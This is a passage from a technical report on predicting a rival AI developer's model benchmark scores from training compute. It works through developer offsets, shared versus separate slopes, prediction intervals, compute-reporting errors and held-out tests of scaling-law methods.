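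A shared slope gives wrong predictions if the rival's own slope is unusual. Maia Polo and colleagues plotted scores against model size and saw visibly different slopes on two hard benchmarks, close to zero for the Pythia family and steep for Alibaba's Qwen2. They link this to training data, since Pythia had far less of it, and they included the term β₃ partly to allow for such differences. The compute-only line has no such term. Pythia's flat line may also be a floor effect, because its models are too weak to register on hard tests. On MMLU they score between 24% and 27%, about what guessing would give.

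One model is also weak evidence about a whole family, because the model might be unusually good. Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, go some way towards handling this. They keep the slopes common but treat each family's offset as a random draw from a normal distribution. An estimate based on few data then moves towards the average family. With one score per model, the standard formula is

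estimated offset = average gap × τ² / (τ² + σ² / n)

where the gap is a model's distance above the common curve, τ is the spread of true offsets between families, σ is the scatter of individual models around their family's line and *n* is the number of models. Suppose that τ is 0.4 and σ is 0.5. A family whose only tested model lies 0.5 above the common curve gets an estimated offset of 0.20. If it had three models with an average gap of 0.5, the estimate would be 0.33.

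Cai and colleagues argue that using separate slopes for every family and benchmark produces too many numbers, a poor fit and weak predictions. Maia Polo and Somerstep are lead authors on both their paper and *Sloth*, so this criticism of the competing method isn't independent.

Their own framework has a weakness when an outsider uses it, because it has no term for an individual model and treats a model's scores on different benchmarks as independent once the family's offset is known. If one model happens to be good at everything, the fit counts its 12 high scores as 12 separate pieces of evidence that the family is efficient. Mertens and colleagues found large residuals, so an estimate from one model is probably less certain than such a fit implies.

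### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a rival has released three models. The common curve fitted to other developers' models is 0.8 × (log₁₀ C − 24), where C is training compute in FLOP, so a typical model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP scores 50%.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Score | Logit | Common curve | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 62% | 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| 3 × 10²⁴ | 67% | 0.7 | 0.38 | 0.32 |
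| 10²⁵ | 77% | 1.2 | 0.80 | 0.40 |

The outsider learns that the rival has a run of 10²⁶ FLOP under way. The common curve alone gives a logit of 1.6, or 83%.

With a shared slope, the rival's offset is the average of the three gaps, 0.41, which is equivalent to a compute factor of 3.2. The predicted logit at 10²⁶ FLOP is 1.6 + 0.41 = 2.01, which corresponds to a score of about 88%.

The outsider could instead ignore the other developers and fit a line to the three points by least squares. The slope is then 0.70, a little flatter than the common slope, and the predicted logit is 1.86, or about 87%. The two lines converge, so the compute factor is no longer constant. It falls from 3.7 at 10²⁴ FLOP to 2.1 at 10²⁶.

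The two predictions are only a point apart, partly because the scores are near the top of the scale. If the test had four options per question, these would be scores corrected for guessing, and the rival's model would answer about 91% of the questions correctly. An outsider who could choose the measure would repeat the exercise on a harder benchmark or on a capability index.

### How uncertain the prediction is

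The point predictions hide a large difference in reliability. For a straight line fitted by least squares, the standard error of a prediction at a new point *x*\* is

σ × √(1 + 1/n + (x\* − x̄)² / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²)

where each *x* is a logarithm of compute, *x̄* is the average over the calibration models, and σ is the spread of the residuals. The 1 under the root represents the new model's own residual, which no amount of past data can remove. The 1/*n* comes from not knowing the height of the line exactly, and the last term comes from not knowing its slope. That term grows with the square of the distance from the calibration models, and it shrinks if they cover a wide range of compute.

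The invented rival's models span one factor of ten in compute, and the new run is about 1.5 factors of ten above their average. The last term is therefore about 4.5, and the standard error is 2.4 times the residual spread. If the outsider takes the slope of 0.8 as given, the last term disappears and the standard error is 1.15 times the spread.

Fitting a slope also leaves less information for estimating the scatter. With three points and two fitted numbers, one degree of freedom remains, or one independent piece of information about the scatter. A shared slope leaves two. After the usual small-sample correction, the 90% interval extends 6.3 standard errors either way with one degree of freedom and 2.9 with two.

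The table gives the resulting 90% intervals. In the middle column, the outsider estimates the scatter from the rival's three models, which happen to lie close to a line, with a spread of roughly 0.1. In the last column, the outsider uses a spread of 0.5, which the 41-fold range found by Mertens and colleagues implies if the residuals follow a normal distribution.

| Fit | Scatter from the rival's three models | Scatter of 0.5 |
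|---|---|---|
| Shared slope | 85–91% | 74–95% |
| Slope from the rival's models only | 55–97% | 47–98% |

The narrow range of 85–91% is hard to believe, since three models can fall close to a line by luck. A cautious outsider would use a range closer to 74–95%, at least until it had seen more of the rival's models.

With a shared slope, extra calibration models improve the prediction little, because most of the uncertainty comes from the next model's own residual. The standard error of the prediction is 1.41 times the residual spread with one calibration model, 1.15 times with three, and never less than 1.00 times. The main benefit of testing more of a rival's models is a better estimate of their scatter.

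These intervals also assume that the rival's slope is exactly 0.8. The shared-slope prediction is the average logit of the rival's models plus the slope times the distance to the new run, so an error of 0.1 in the slope moves the predicted logit by 0.15. If developers' true slopes vary with a standard deviation of 0.2, the 74–95% interval widens to 72–96%.

If the scatter is 0.5, a slope estimated from the three models alone has a standard error of 0.7, as large as the estimate itself. Using the common slope is then better unless developers' slopes differ enormously. If the scatter really were 0.1, the standard error would be only 0.14, and a slope that differed from other developers' by more than that could be worth estimating separately.

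The outsider can improve a separate slope by choosing its calibration models well. Ruan and colleagues use the matrix version of the prediction-error formula to decide which models are worth testing. For a subset *M* of all the available models, the expected error is proportional to

Tr(XᵀX (X_MᵀX_M)⁻¹)

where each row of *X* describes one model, X_M contains only the rows for the subset, and Tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. The formula doesn't involve the scores that one wants to predict, so an analyst can compare subsets before running the new test. With 12 of 47 models chosen in this way, Ruan and colleagues kept the overall accuracy of their predictions, whereas random choices did much worse.

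When a line is fitted against compute, the standard error is smaller if the models are far apart in compute. If the invented rival also had a model at 10²² FLOP, the standard error with a separate slope would fall from 2.4 to about 1.5 times the residual spread. The extra model would help only if the rival had trained it in the same way as the others. A small model distilled from a large one would score too high for its compute and make the line too flat. A very weak model might score near chance, where the logit is unreliable.

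Noise in the test itself is usually a smaller problem. On 200 questions, a score of 77% has a sampling error of about 0.17 in log-odds, well below a residual spread of 0.5. An outsider who can ask only a limited number of questions could get more reliable scaling estimates with the method in *Item Response Scaling Laws* (Truong, Tu and colleagues), which separates a model's ability from the characteristics of each question.

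### When errors in reported compute cancel

The compute figures are uncertain too, but some errors in them don't affect the prediction. Suppose the rival reports *k* times its true compute for every model. On the logarithmic scale, every calibration point moves sideways by log₁₀ *k*, so the slope stays the same and the fitted offset falls by *b* × log₁₀ *k*. If the rival misreports the next run by the same factor, that run also moves by log₁₀ *k*. This raises its position on the common curve by *b* × log₁₀ *k*, which cancels the fall in the offset.

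If the invented rival reports half its true compute, its models appear to have used 5 × 10²³, 1.5 × 10²⁴ and 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The offset rises from 0.41 to 0.65, and the compute factor doubles to 6.4. The rival reports the next run as 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the common curve gives 1.36 at that compute. Adding 0.65 gives 2.01, the same 88% as before. The outsider overestimates the rival's efficiency by a factor of two but still makes the right prediction. Underreporting also leaves the prediction unchanged if the outsider fits the slope to the rival's models alone.

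The errors don't cancel if the outsider estimates the next run's compute from chips and power. The outsider would then correctly place the run at 10²⁶ FLOP but add an offset of 0.65 that was fitted to the understated compute figures. The predicted logit would be 2.25, or 90%, as if the run had used twice its actual compute.

Overstating compute is more worrying, because it makes a hidden model look weaker than it is. If the rival claimed three times its true compute for the released models, its apparent compute factor would fall from 3.2 to 1.1. An inspector who had correctly measured the hidden run would then predict 84%, almost the same as for a typical developer. Checking the token count against chip-hours would not expose the false claim if the rival had inflated both.

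An honest rival can cause the same mismatch. A count based on parameters and tokens may leave out some of the compute, such as that used for reinforcement learning or generating synthetic data, while an estimate from chips and power includes everything the chips ran. To assess an undeclared run, the outsider should therefore also try to estimate the compute of at least one released model from chips. If the result is consistently higher than the published count, the outsider can correct for the difference.

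Errors that vary from model to model don't cancel, even when the rival reports every run, but they partly average out with a shared slope. Suppose the invented rival's largest released model really used 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP instead of 10²⁵. With a shared slope, using the true figure lowers the prediction from 88% to 87%, a drop of 0.08 in logits. With a slope fitted to the rival's models alone, the prediction falls from 87% to 83%, a drop of 0.29 in logits, because the largest model has so much influence on the slope.

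Errors of this kind in other developers' figures make the common slope too flat. The fitted slope equals the true slope multiplied by the ratio of the variance in true log compute to the variance in estimated log compute. If the models' true compute has a standard deviation of a factor of ten, and every estimate has Epoch AI's Likely grade, a true slope of 0.8 would give a fitted slope of about 0.58. With Confident estimates, the fitted slope would be about 0.74. For the invented rival, using 0.58 would lower the prediction from 88% to about 84%.

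Uncertainty about the new run's compute widens the forecast further. With a shared slope and a residual spread of 0.5, the outsider's 90% interval is 74–95% when the compute is known exactly. The interval becomes 73–95% if the outsider knows the compute to within a factor of 3 either way, and 62–97% if the factor is 31, which is Epoch AI's range for speculative estimates.

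## Regressions across many developers

The forecasts for the invented rival used a common slope of about 0.8 and a residual spread of 0.5, both from the regression by Mertens and colleagues. Before relying on these figures, an outsider needs to know how precise they are and whether they hold for one company's largest models, since they were fitted to hundreds of mostly small ones.

### How the regression works

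The full equation is

logit(score) = β₀ + β × log₁₀ C + δ + ν + ε

where β is the slope, δ is the effect of the release period, ν is the developer offset and ε is the model residual. Mertens and colleagues divide October 2022 to March 2025 into three periods of nine to twelve months. They give ten major developers an offset each and sort all the others into three groups by the average size of their training runs. The group with the smallest runs is the reference. Compute is 6 × parameters × tokens.

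In these symbols, the compute factor for an offset ν is 10^(ν / β).

Most of the scores come from a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models and tested every model on the leaderboard in the same way. The scores for closed models come from a leaderboard run by the makers of MMLU-Pro, which includes some results that developers reported themselves. Neither source lists training tokens, so Mertens and colleagues collected those by hand. They found counts for 211 base models, which underlie 770 leaderboard entries. Many of these entries are therefore modified versions of a base model and usually have the same token count as that model.

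Only 122 of the 809 models come from the ten major developers, so the slope of 0.789 mostly reflects other developers' models. Across the whole sample, compute explains 32% of the variation in scores and developer offsets explain 14%. These shares come from a Shapley decomposition, which averages how much each factor adds to the fit over every order in which the factors can be added. The residuals account for 47%. Among the major developers alone, compute explains 45% and the residuals account for 36%.

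Mertens and colleagues left out ten reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps before answering, because they had no data on the compute used for those steps. Including these models hardly changes the decomposition, but ten are too few to show much about how such systems scale.

### How precisely the data fix one developer's offset

The last column below uses the published standard errors to give an approximate 95% range for each compute factor. The range is 10^((offset ± 1.96 × standard error) / 0.789), which assumes that the slope, 0.789, is exactly right.

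| Developer | Offset | Standard error | Compute factor | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 0.282 | 0.224 | 2.3 | 0.6–8 |
| Meta | 0.535 | 0.278 | 4.8 | 1.0–23 |
| Google | 0.627 | 0.198 | 6.2 | 2.0–19 |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 0.667 | 0.198 | 7.0 | 2.3–22 |
| Anthropic | 0.740 | 0.663 | 8.7 | 0.2–385 |
| OpenAI | 0.805 | 0.692 | 10 | 0.2–550 |
| xAI | 0.890 | 0.745 | 13 | 0.2–950 |
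| 01.AI | 1.071 | 0.159 | 23 | 9–57 |
| Microsoft | 1.407 | 0.086 | 61 | 37–99 |
| Nvidia | 1.412 | 0.070 | 62 | 41–92 |

The ranges are narrowest for companies whose small open-weight models do well, and widest for the three whose closed models an outsider would most want to predict. Anthropic might be anywhere from five times less efficient than a typical small developer to hundreds of times more efficient. The ranges for DeepSeek, OpenAI and xAI also include 1, so these data can't establish that any of the four beats the reference group at equal compute.

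The range for Anthropic probably overstates the outsider's uncertainty. Anthropic trains with far more compute than the small developers in the reference group, so its offset depends on extending the common line a long way. If the true slope were one standard error (0.192) steeper, the line would be 0.67 higher at a distance of 3.5 powers of ten, and Anthropic's offset would fall by the same amount, which is about the size of the offset's published standard error. But an outsider predicting Anthropic's next model starts from its previous ones, where a slope that is too flat and an offset that is too high cancel out. The slope error then matters only over the distance to the new run, and for a tenfold increase in compute it is only 0.19 in log-odds.

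The ranges for Microsoft and Nvidia, by contrast, are too narrow. Mertens and colleagues cluster their standard errors by developer to allow for correlated errors among one company's models. But when a developer has its own offset, its residuals must sum to zero, so the clustered standard error excludes the scatter among that developer's models. If Microsoft had ten models in the sample with a residual spread of 0.5, the scatter alone would add an error of about 0.16, nearly twice the published figure.

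A high offset also does not necessarily mean a better training method. Mertens and colleagues include access to a teacher model for distillation among the advantages an offset captures, and the student's compute figure leaves out the compute used to train the teacher.

They tested whether the offsets depended on how the regression treated time, since a company that released most of its models late could appear efficient merely because methods had improved. Replacing the three periods with quarters, or with a smooth monthly trend, gave similar compute factors. But they had too few models per company to run the test an outsider most needs, which is whether any offset changed during the period.

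### Scale at the frontier and the compute figures behind it

At the frontier, Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of performance to scale. They put the share due to compute at 77% for Llama-2-70B, the best model of the first period, and 88% for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the best of the last. These shares are hard to interpret on a log-odds scale because they depend on the amount of compute used as the starting point. The change between the two models is easier to interpret. The score, corrected for guessing, rose from 30.2% to 84.6%, or by 2.5 in log-odds. Scale contributed +2.9, general progress in methods +0.7, and the difference between OpenAI's and Meta's offsets +0.3. The residuals contributed −1.3 because GPT-4.5 scored lower relative to the regression's prediction than Llama-2-70B did.

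These numbers depend on GPT-4.5's training compute, which OpenAI has not published. Mertens and colleagues use 10²⁷·⁶ FLOP, or about 4 × 10²⁷. They take such figures for closed models from LifeArchitect, a website where the analyst Alan Thompson publishes estimates of model size and training data.

Epoch AI's hardware evidence points to a much lower figure. It estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. Assuming 30% utilisation in the low case and 50% in the high case, that comes to between 0.9 × 10²⁶ and 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Even if 100,000 chips had run at their full 16-bit speed for 165 days, they would have performed only 1.4 × 10²⁷ operations. Epoch AI also has an estimate of 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but it can't serve as an independent check because Epoch AI inferred it from benchmark scores.

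With 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, near the middle of the hardware range, and the same slope, scale would contribute 2.0 instead of 2.9, and the residuals about −0.4 instead of −1.3. Scale would still account for about four fifths of the improvement, so the main finding would still hold for this pair of models, but GPT-4.5 would no longer look inefficient. An outsider using the published figure would have concluded that OpenAI's latest large run had gone badly.

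Thompson (2026) describes his figures as best-informed centre points and says that an estimate of 2 trillion parameters means roughly 1 to 3 trillion, or up to 4 trillion on a wider band. He also estimates the number of tokens, starting from a ratio of tokens to parameters. If both numbers are off by a factor of two in the same direction, the compute estimate is off by a factor of four. His best evidence is that he estimated 3 trillion parameters for xAI's Grok-3 and Grok-4, and the company's chief executive later gave the same number. This supports his estimates of total parameters, but compute depends on active parameters and tokens.

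The regression is also somewhat circular, because Thompson uses jumps in benchmark scores, including MMLU-Pro scores, as one of several clues to a model's size. This will pull closed models towards the common line and hide real differences between their developers.

Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without 16 closed models whose figures came from LifeArchitect. DeepSeek-V3, the best remaining model, scored 73.2%, which is 1.8 higher in log-odds than Llama-2-70B's score. Scale contributes 1.5 of that rise, so it again accounts for about four fifths of the improvement. The table for this check gives the total rise as 2.5, which must be a misprint because it doesn't match the two scores.

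But the check itself overstates DeepSeek-V3's compute by a factor of about 18. It uses 10²⁵·⁸ FLOP, which matches a count of all the model's parameters instead of only the active ones. With the usual estimate of 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the same slope, scale would contribute only 0.5 of the 1.8. Most of the improvement would have come from better methods, both general and DeepSeek's own. So the claim that compute drives the frontier looks sound for OpenAI, which had a great deal of compute, but doubtful for DeepSeek.

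The same overcount would make DeepSeek's compute factor of 2.3 too low. If compute were overcounted 18-fold for every DeepSeek model in the sample, the corrected factor would be about 41. The company's earlier dense models are unaffected, so the true factor is probably between 2.3 and 41, but it could well be outside the 0.6–8 range in the table. The standard error measures how well the line fits the recorded compute, so it doesn't account for errors in the record.

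### How much one developer's models scatter

The next model's own residual adds to the uncertainty about the offset. Among the major developers' models, the 90th percentile is 41 times the 10th. These percentiles are 2.56 standard deviations apart in a normal distribution, which implies a standard deviation of log₁₀(41) / 2.56 = 0.63 powers of ten.

With a shared slope and *n* calibration models, the 95% uncertainty in the next model's effective compute is a factor of

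10^(1.96 × 0.63 × √(1 + 1/n))

either way. This gives 55 for one calibration model, 27 for three and 20 for ten. No number of calibration models would bring it below 17. If frontier training compute grows fivefold a year, a factor of 27 is about two years of growth. For the invented rival, it means a predicted score of anything from 71% to 96%.

A rival's flagship models probably scatter less than this. The 122 models range from small experiments to the largest products, and Mertens and colleagues suggest that specialisation and fine-tuning explain some of the residuals, whereas a flagship is normally a general-purpose model. Its developer also does experimental runs before the final one, which makes an expensive failure at the end less likely. Some of the scatter probably comes from wrong compute figures, such as DeepSeek-V3's, and some from steady improvement in a company's methods, which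 a fixed offset can't capture.

Epoch AI fitted a curve of score against compute for each of several benchmarks, using only models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama-3 family. It then removed models one at a time and estimated each one's compute from its scores.

| Model removed | True compute (FLOP) | Estimated compute (FLOP) | Error (factor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 |
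| Qwen-2 | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 3.4 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 7.9 × 10²⁴ | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 1.9 |
| Llama-3-405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 2.6 × 10²⁵ | 1.5 |

Across all of Epoch AI's tests, the average error was a factor of 2.2, and 90% of errors fell between factors of 1.1 and 5.0. If the residuals in the large regression are roughly normal, their average size is a factor of 3.2, and one in twenty is larger than a factor of 17. If a rival's flagships scattered as little as the models in Epoch AI's test, three calibration models would leave an uncertainty of about a factor of 9 in either direction, instead of 27.

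The comparison somewhat favors the flagship models. Epoch AI took the median estimate across many benchmarks, which evens out a model's strengths and weaknesses, whereas Mertens and colleagues used one benchmark. Epoch AI also excluded a few inefficient models in advance, all from only three developers. An outsider can test a rival's models on many benchmarks too, but it can't know in advance that the next model will be efficient.

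The two flagships in the frontier comparison also deviate a lot from their developers' lines. From the published coefficients, Llama-2-70B was about 13 times as efficient as Meta's line predicts, and GPT-4.5 was about a quarter as efficient as OpenAI's line predicts. If GPT-4.5 used 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and OpenAI's offset stayed the same, it would instead be about four times as efficient as the line predicts. Llama-2-70B's deviation is harder to dismiss because Meta published the model's parameter and token counts. However, it was the best model of its period, and choosing the best scorer tends to pick a model with a large positive residual.

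The scatter is larger still on a narrower skill. Mertens and colleagues repeated the regression on 785 models with MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition problems. The main pattern held, with scale accounting for about three quarters of frontier performance. But the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles rose from 41-fold to 186-fold. With that much scatter, an estimate of the next model's effective compute would be uncertain by a factor of about 100 in either direction, even after three calibration models. Some developers may have trained specifically for mathematics. The scores were also less comparable, because the leaderboard tested each model with four worked examples and the source for closed models used none. The result is discouraging for anyone worried about one dangerous skill, because a developer can improve a single skill much more than its overall compute would suggest.

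### A flatter slope among larger models

Mertens and colleagues also fitted the equation separately to the smaller and larger half of the major developers' models, divided at the median compute.

| Sample | Models | Slope | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All developers | 809 | 0.789 | 0.192 |
| Major developers | 122 | 0.885 | 0.142 |
| Major developers, smaller models | 61 | 1.096 | 0.240 |
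| Major developers, larger models | 61 | 0.467 | 0.116 |

The slope among the larger models is less than half that among the smaller ones. The difference is 0.63, about 2.4 times its standard error if the two estimates are independent, so it's unlikely to be due to chance alone.

An outsider almost always wants to predict a model at the upper end, where the flatter slope applies. For the invented rival, the shared slope of 0.8 gave 88% at 10²⁶ FLOP. With the same three models, a slope of 0.467 gives 82% and a slope of 1.096 gives 92%. The 92% forecast implies fewer than half as many failed tasks as the 82% forecast.

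Compute factors change even more. A gap of 0.5 in log-odds is equivalent to 2.9 times the compute on the steep slope, 4.3 times on the common slope and 12 times on the flat slope. The factor of 27 calculated above uses the common slope. If large models scatter just as much in log-odds, their effective compute is far more uncertain, although their scores are no more uncertain.

Part of the flattening may be an artefact. MMLU-Pro may contain faulty questions, which would hold the best models' scores below 100%, and GPT-4.5 already scored about 85%. Errors in the compute estimates also tend to flatten a fitted line, and they are worst for large closed models and for sparse models whose compute was calculated from total parameters. If the largest models used less compute than recorded, the real slope is steeper than 0.467. But additional compute may really raise scores less at the top of this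 test. The published results can't separate these explanations, so an outsider should calculate its forecast with both slopes.

Mertens and colleagues tested whether the slope changed between the three periods and found no statistically significant difference. The slope was 0.642 in the first period and 0.160 higher in the last, but the standard error of that difference was 0.193, so the change could have been anything from about −0.2 to +0.5. The test would therefore have missed quite a large change.

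The developers' relative positions also depend on which models go into the fit. The next table gives the ratio of one developer's compute factor to another's, which doesn't depend on the choice of reference group.

| Comparison | All 809 models | Major developers, smaller models | Major developers, larger models |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek relative to Meta | 0.5 | 1.8 | 7.4 |
| Microsoft relative to Google | 9.7 | 18 | 1.2 |

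Microsoft's large advantage over Google almost disappears among the larger models. DeepSeek goes from half as efficient as Meta among the smaller models to seven times as efficient among the larger ones, even though overcounting its sparse models' compute makes it look less efficient. Some of these changes are noise, because each half has only 61 models. But they suggest that an offset measured on a company's small models doesn't predict the offset for its flagships well.

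Choosing calibration models far apart in compute, as statistical advice recommends, helps only if one straight line fits all of them. An outsider with enough models could check this by fitting the line with and without the small ones. If the forecast changes a lot, the one based on the larger models is more trustworthy.

### How much data and design choices add

Some of what Mertens and colleagues attribute to developers and residuals must come from choices an outsider could learn about, such as the mixture of training data. In *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) measured how much such information improves predictions, using 92 open-weight models released between 2019 and 2024. All were dense pre-trained models with no later fine-tuning, and they ranged from 11 million to 110 billion parameters.

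They first predicted each model's benchmark scores from its number of parameters and training tokens, then added details of its architecture and data. Their method combines many decision trees, which group the models by features such as whether more than a fifth of the training data was code. They fitted it to two thirds of the models at a time and tested it on the rest. The table gives the average error in percentage points.

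| Benchmark | Guessing the median score | Log-linear fit on scale | Trees, scale only | Trees, all features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge, five examples) | 12.3 | 8.4 | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 15.7 | 11.0 | 6.0 | 5.1 |
| HumanEval (coding) | 11.8 | 8.6 | 8.1 | 6.9 |
| Lambada (predicting a passage's last word) | 16.9 | 9.6 | 9.5 | 6.9 |

The extra information reduced the error on every benchmark, by a useful but modest 3% to 28%. The shape of the curve mattered more on MMLU, where replacing the log-linear fit with trees cut the error by more than half using the same two inputs. Adding the extra features cut it by only another 11%.

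An outsider can't use the trees to predict a run larger than those in the data, because the trees can only assign a new model to a group formed from that data. Liu and colleagues say they designed the method for interpolation, and they had few models above 50 billion parameters. Their errors of 3 to 7 points are for models inside the range of the data, so an outsider extending a curve beyond its calibration models should expect larger errors.

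Details of the training data mattered more than details of the architecture, which agrees with Kaplan and colleagues' early finding that a network's shape has little effect. The share of code in the training data was among the most informative features. Models with more than about 20–25% code did better on HumanEval and worse on several language tests, and the best compromise seemed to be 15–25%. These are correlations among models that differ in many ways, so Liu and colleagues also trained small 460-million-parameter models on different data mixtures. The results largely agreed with the correlations.

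A rival that doubled the share of code in its training data could gain on coding tests and lose on language tests with no change in compute. A curve fitted to its earlier models would then underestimate its coding scores and overestimate its language scores, and averaging the tests might hide both errors. This is a reason to estimate a separate offset for each skill of interest.

An outsider can sometimes detect a change in the training data mixture without the developer's help. Liu and colleagues had each model write 5,000 to 10,000 texts with no prompt, then used another language model to sort them into web pages, code, books and other kinds. Across models with documented data, the share of web text in the output correlated at 0.92 with its share in the training data. The method needs a raw pre-trained model, which developers of closed models don't normally offer. If a rival releases raw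 weights, an outsider could use the method to check whether the latest calibration model was trained on much the same mixture as the earlier ones.

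## Tests on models held out of the fit

A regression's residuals measure how well it fits the models used to build it, so they don't show how well it would predict a new model. To test prediction, researchers hold some models out, fit the curve to the rest, and compare the held-out models' predicted scores with their actual ones. What the forecaster is told about the held-out models matters to an outsider, because some tests provide far more than a compute figure.

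### Predictions that start from measured scores

Ruan and colleagues fitted their curves to the 47 of their 77 models that used no more training compute than Llama-2-7B (8.4 × 10²² FLOP), then tested the curves on the other 30. Some of the tasks, such as unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian, were ones that other researchers had called emergent, meaning that performance seemed to jump from near chance to a high level at some scale. The curves accurately predicted the stronger models' performance on these tasks, even though the weaker models did poorly on them.

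But these predictions used the held-out models' own scores on standard benchmarks such as MMLU. When Ruan and colleagues predicted from training compute instead, the errors were much larger, and the curve fitted even the 47 weaker models badly. They attribute this to differences in efficiency between model families. Their compute-only version used a single curve for all developers, whereas an outsider would give the rival its own offset, so the comparison is too harsh on the outsider's method.

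Compute was a better predictor on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. It predicted the average score reasonably well, possibly because averaging over many tasks removes noise, but it did not predict the scores of Microsoft's Phi models well. This is a reason to forecast a capability index rather than the score on one narrow test.

Ruan and colleagues also published their fitted formulas in May 2024, before many of the models later used to test them existed. By September they had collected 20 newer models from eight families, including Alibaba's Qwen2-72B and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The Llama model used about 450 times as much compute as the cutoff. The formulas predicted the newer models' performance well on the emergent tasks. They were somewhat off on GSM8K when models answered without reasoning steps, but they still followed the general trend and were more accurate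 than predictions based on compute.

Because the formulas were published in advance, nobody could adjust them to suit the results. This makes the test good evidence that scores on common benchmarks still predict scores on other tasks for a new generation of models. The test did not cover predicting Llama 3.1 405B's benchmark scores from its compute.

Once a rival has released a model, an outsider can use the same relation to estimate from cheap tests how the model would do on expensive ones. The outsider should allow for the estimate being too low, which is the worse error for somebody worried about dangerous capabilities. In a harder version of their test on AgentBench, which measures how well models perform as agents, Ruan and colleagues held out a fifth of the models and found that their curve somewhat underestimated those models' performance.

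### Predictions from a family's smallest model

The tests in *Sloth* are closer to the problem an outsider faces. Maia Polo and colleagues took one model family at a time, kept only its smallest model in the data, and predicted the larger ones without using any of their scores. They treated a family's base and instruction-tuned models as two families and, when testing one, removed the other from the fit so that scores from closely related models could not inform the predictions.

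The table gives the average error in percentage points, as reported in an earlier version of the paper. The first two methods use only compute. *Sloth* uses parameters and training tokens, here with three underlying skills.

| Benchmark | One curve for all families | Shared slope, family's own offset | *Sloth* |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 9.4 | 6.5 | 4.8 |
| ARC (school science) | 6.2 | 3.0 | 2.8 |
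| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 7.1 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| Winogrande (what a pronoun refers to) | 5.2 | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| TruthfulQA (avoiding common falsehoods) | 6.4 | 9.0 | 4.9 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 12.4 | 5.7 | 6.3 |
| **Average of these six** | 7.8 | 4.9 | 4.2 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 9.4 | 5.1 | 4.8 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) | 4.5 | 3.6 | 2.5 |
| MATH Level 5 (competition problems) | 4.2 | 2.6 | 4.1 |
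| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 2.6 | 2.5 | 2.4 |
| MuSR (reasoning about stories) | 2.8 | 4.4 | 4.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder general knowledge) | 5.6 | 4.5 | 3.1 |
| **Average of these six** | 4.9 | 3.8 | 3.5 |

Testing a single small model from the family cut the average error from 7.8 to 4.9 points on the older benchmarks and from 4.9 to 3.8 on the newer ones. Knowing the parameter and token counts separately reduced the error less, which is reassuring for someone who has only a compute figure for the hidden run.

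The family's offset made the predictions worse on TruthfulQA and MuSR. Larger models don't reliably score higher on TruthfulQA. In Ruan and colleagues' data, scores fall from 48% to 33% as the Pythia models grow from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, so a small model's high score is a poor predictor of a larger model's score. An outsider should check that scores on a test rise with compute before using it. The small errors on GPQA are weak evidence of accuracy, because many of these models were probably close to guessing, which left little to predict.

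On MMLU-Pro, the shared-slope line missed by 4.5 points on average. The regression by Mertens and colleagues suggests a larger error. If the residuals for the small and large models each had a spread of 0.5 in log-odds, the average error would be about 13 points for models scoring around 50% and about 9 for models scoring around 20%. So models in one family seem to lie closer to a common line than one developer's models do in general. This makes sense because a family largely shares its data and training method, while the developer offsets in that regression cover several generations and many modified models. Very weak models also lower the average error because their scores can hardly vary.

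The size gap between the small model and the large one also matters. In Maia Polo and colleagues' results on the six older benchmarks, extrapolating the shared-slope line from 6 billion parameters to 34 billion for Yi-1.5, from the Chinese company 01.AI, gave an error of 2.3 points, down from 11.0 with one curve for all families. For Qwen2, the line was extrapolated from 0.5 billion to 72 billion, and the offset only reduced the error from 9.8 points to 8.7.

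A further experiment kept the two smallest models of each family in the data, which is enough to fit a line with its own slope. This line missed the remaining Qwen2 models by 18.5 points on average. It missed by 8.8 points for Llama-2 and 6.5 for Yi-1.5, where only the largest model remained to be predicted. *Sloth*, with two skills and common slopes, missed by 5.9, 6.6 and 2.1 points. A line always fits two points exactly, so anything peculiar about either model affects the slope. The smaller errors with common slopes agree with the earlier calculation for the invented rival, where the common slope gave much narrower intervals.

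When too few models have been tested, fitting even the family's offset can lead to overfitting. Maia Polo and colleagues dropped it for this reason when they predicted Llama-2-70B's performance on AgentBench. Tests of dangerous capabilities often have the same problem because few models have scores on them.

A rival could also let a hidden model attempt each problem many times. To predict how much this would help, Maia Polo and colleagues estimated the probability *p* that a model with given skills solves each question in a set of mathematics problems. The expected share of questions solved at least once in *k* attempts is the average of

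1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A fit to seven models' probabilities of solving questions accurately predicted the results of three larger models. A model that solves a question 5% of the time has a 40% chance of solving it within 10 attempts and a 99% chance within 100. A forecast of one-attempt performance can therefore badly understate what a rival could do when it can check answers automatically.

The item-response scaling laws of Truong and colleagues (2026) also work question by question, so an analyst can use them to compare models that answered different questions.

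### The number and size of the calibration models

Researchers have published far more data on training loss than on benchmark scores, so loss makes it easier to study how many models an outsider needs and how large they should be. In *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2025) collected the losses of 485 models from more than 40 families and fitted over 1,000 scaling laws. For each family, they held out the largest models and predicted their loss from the smaller ones.

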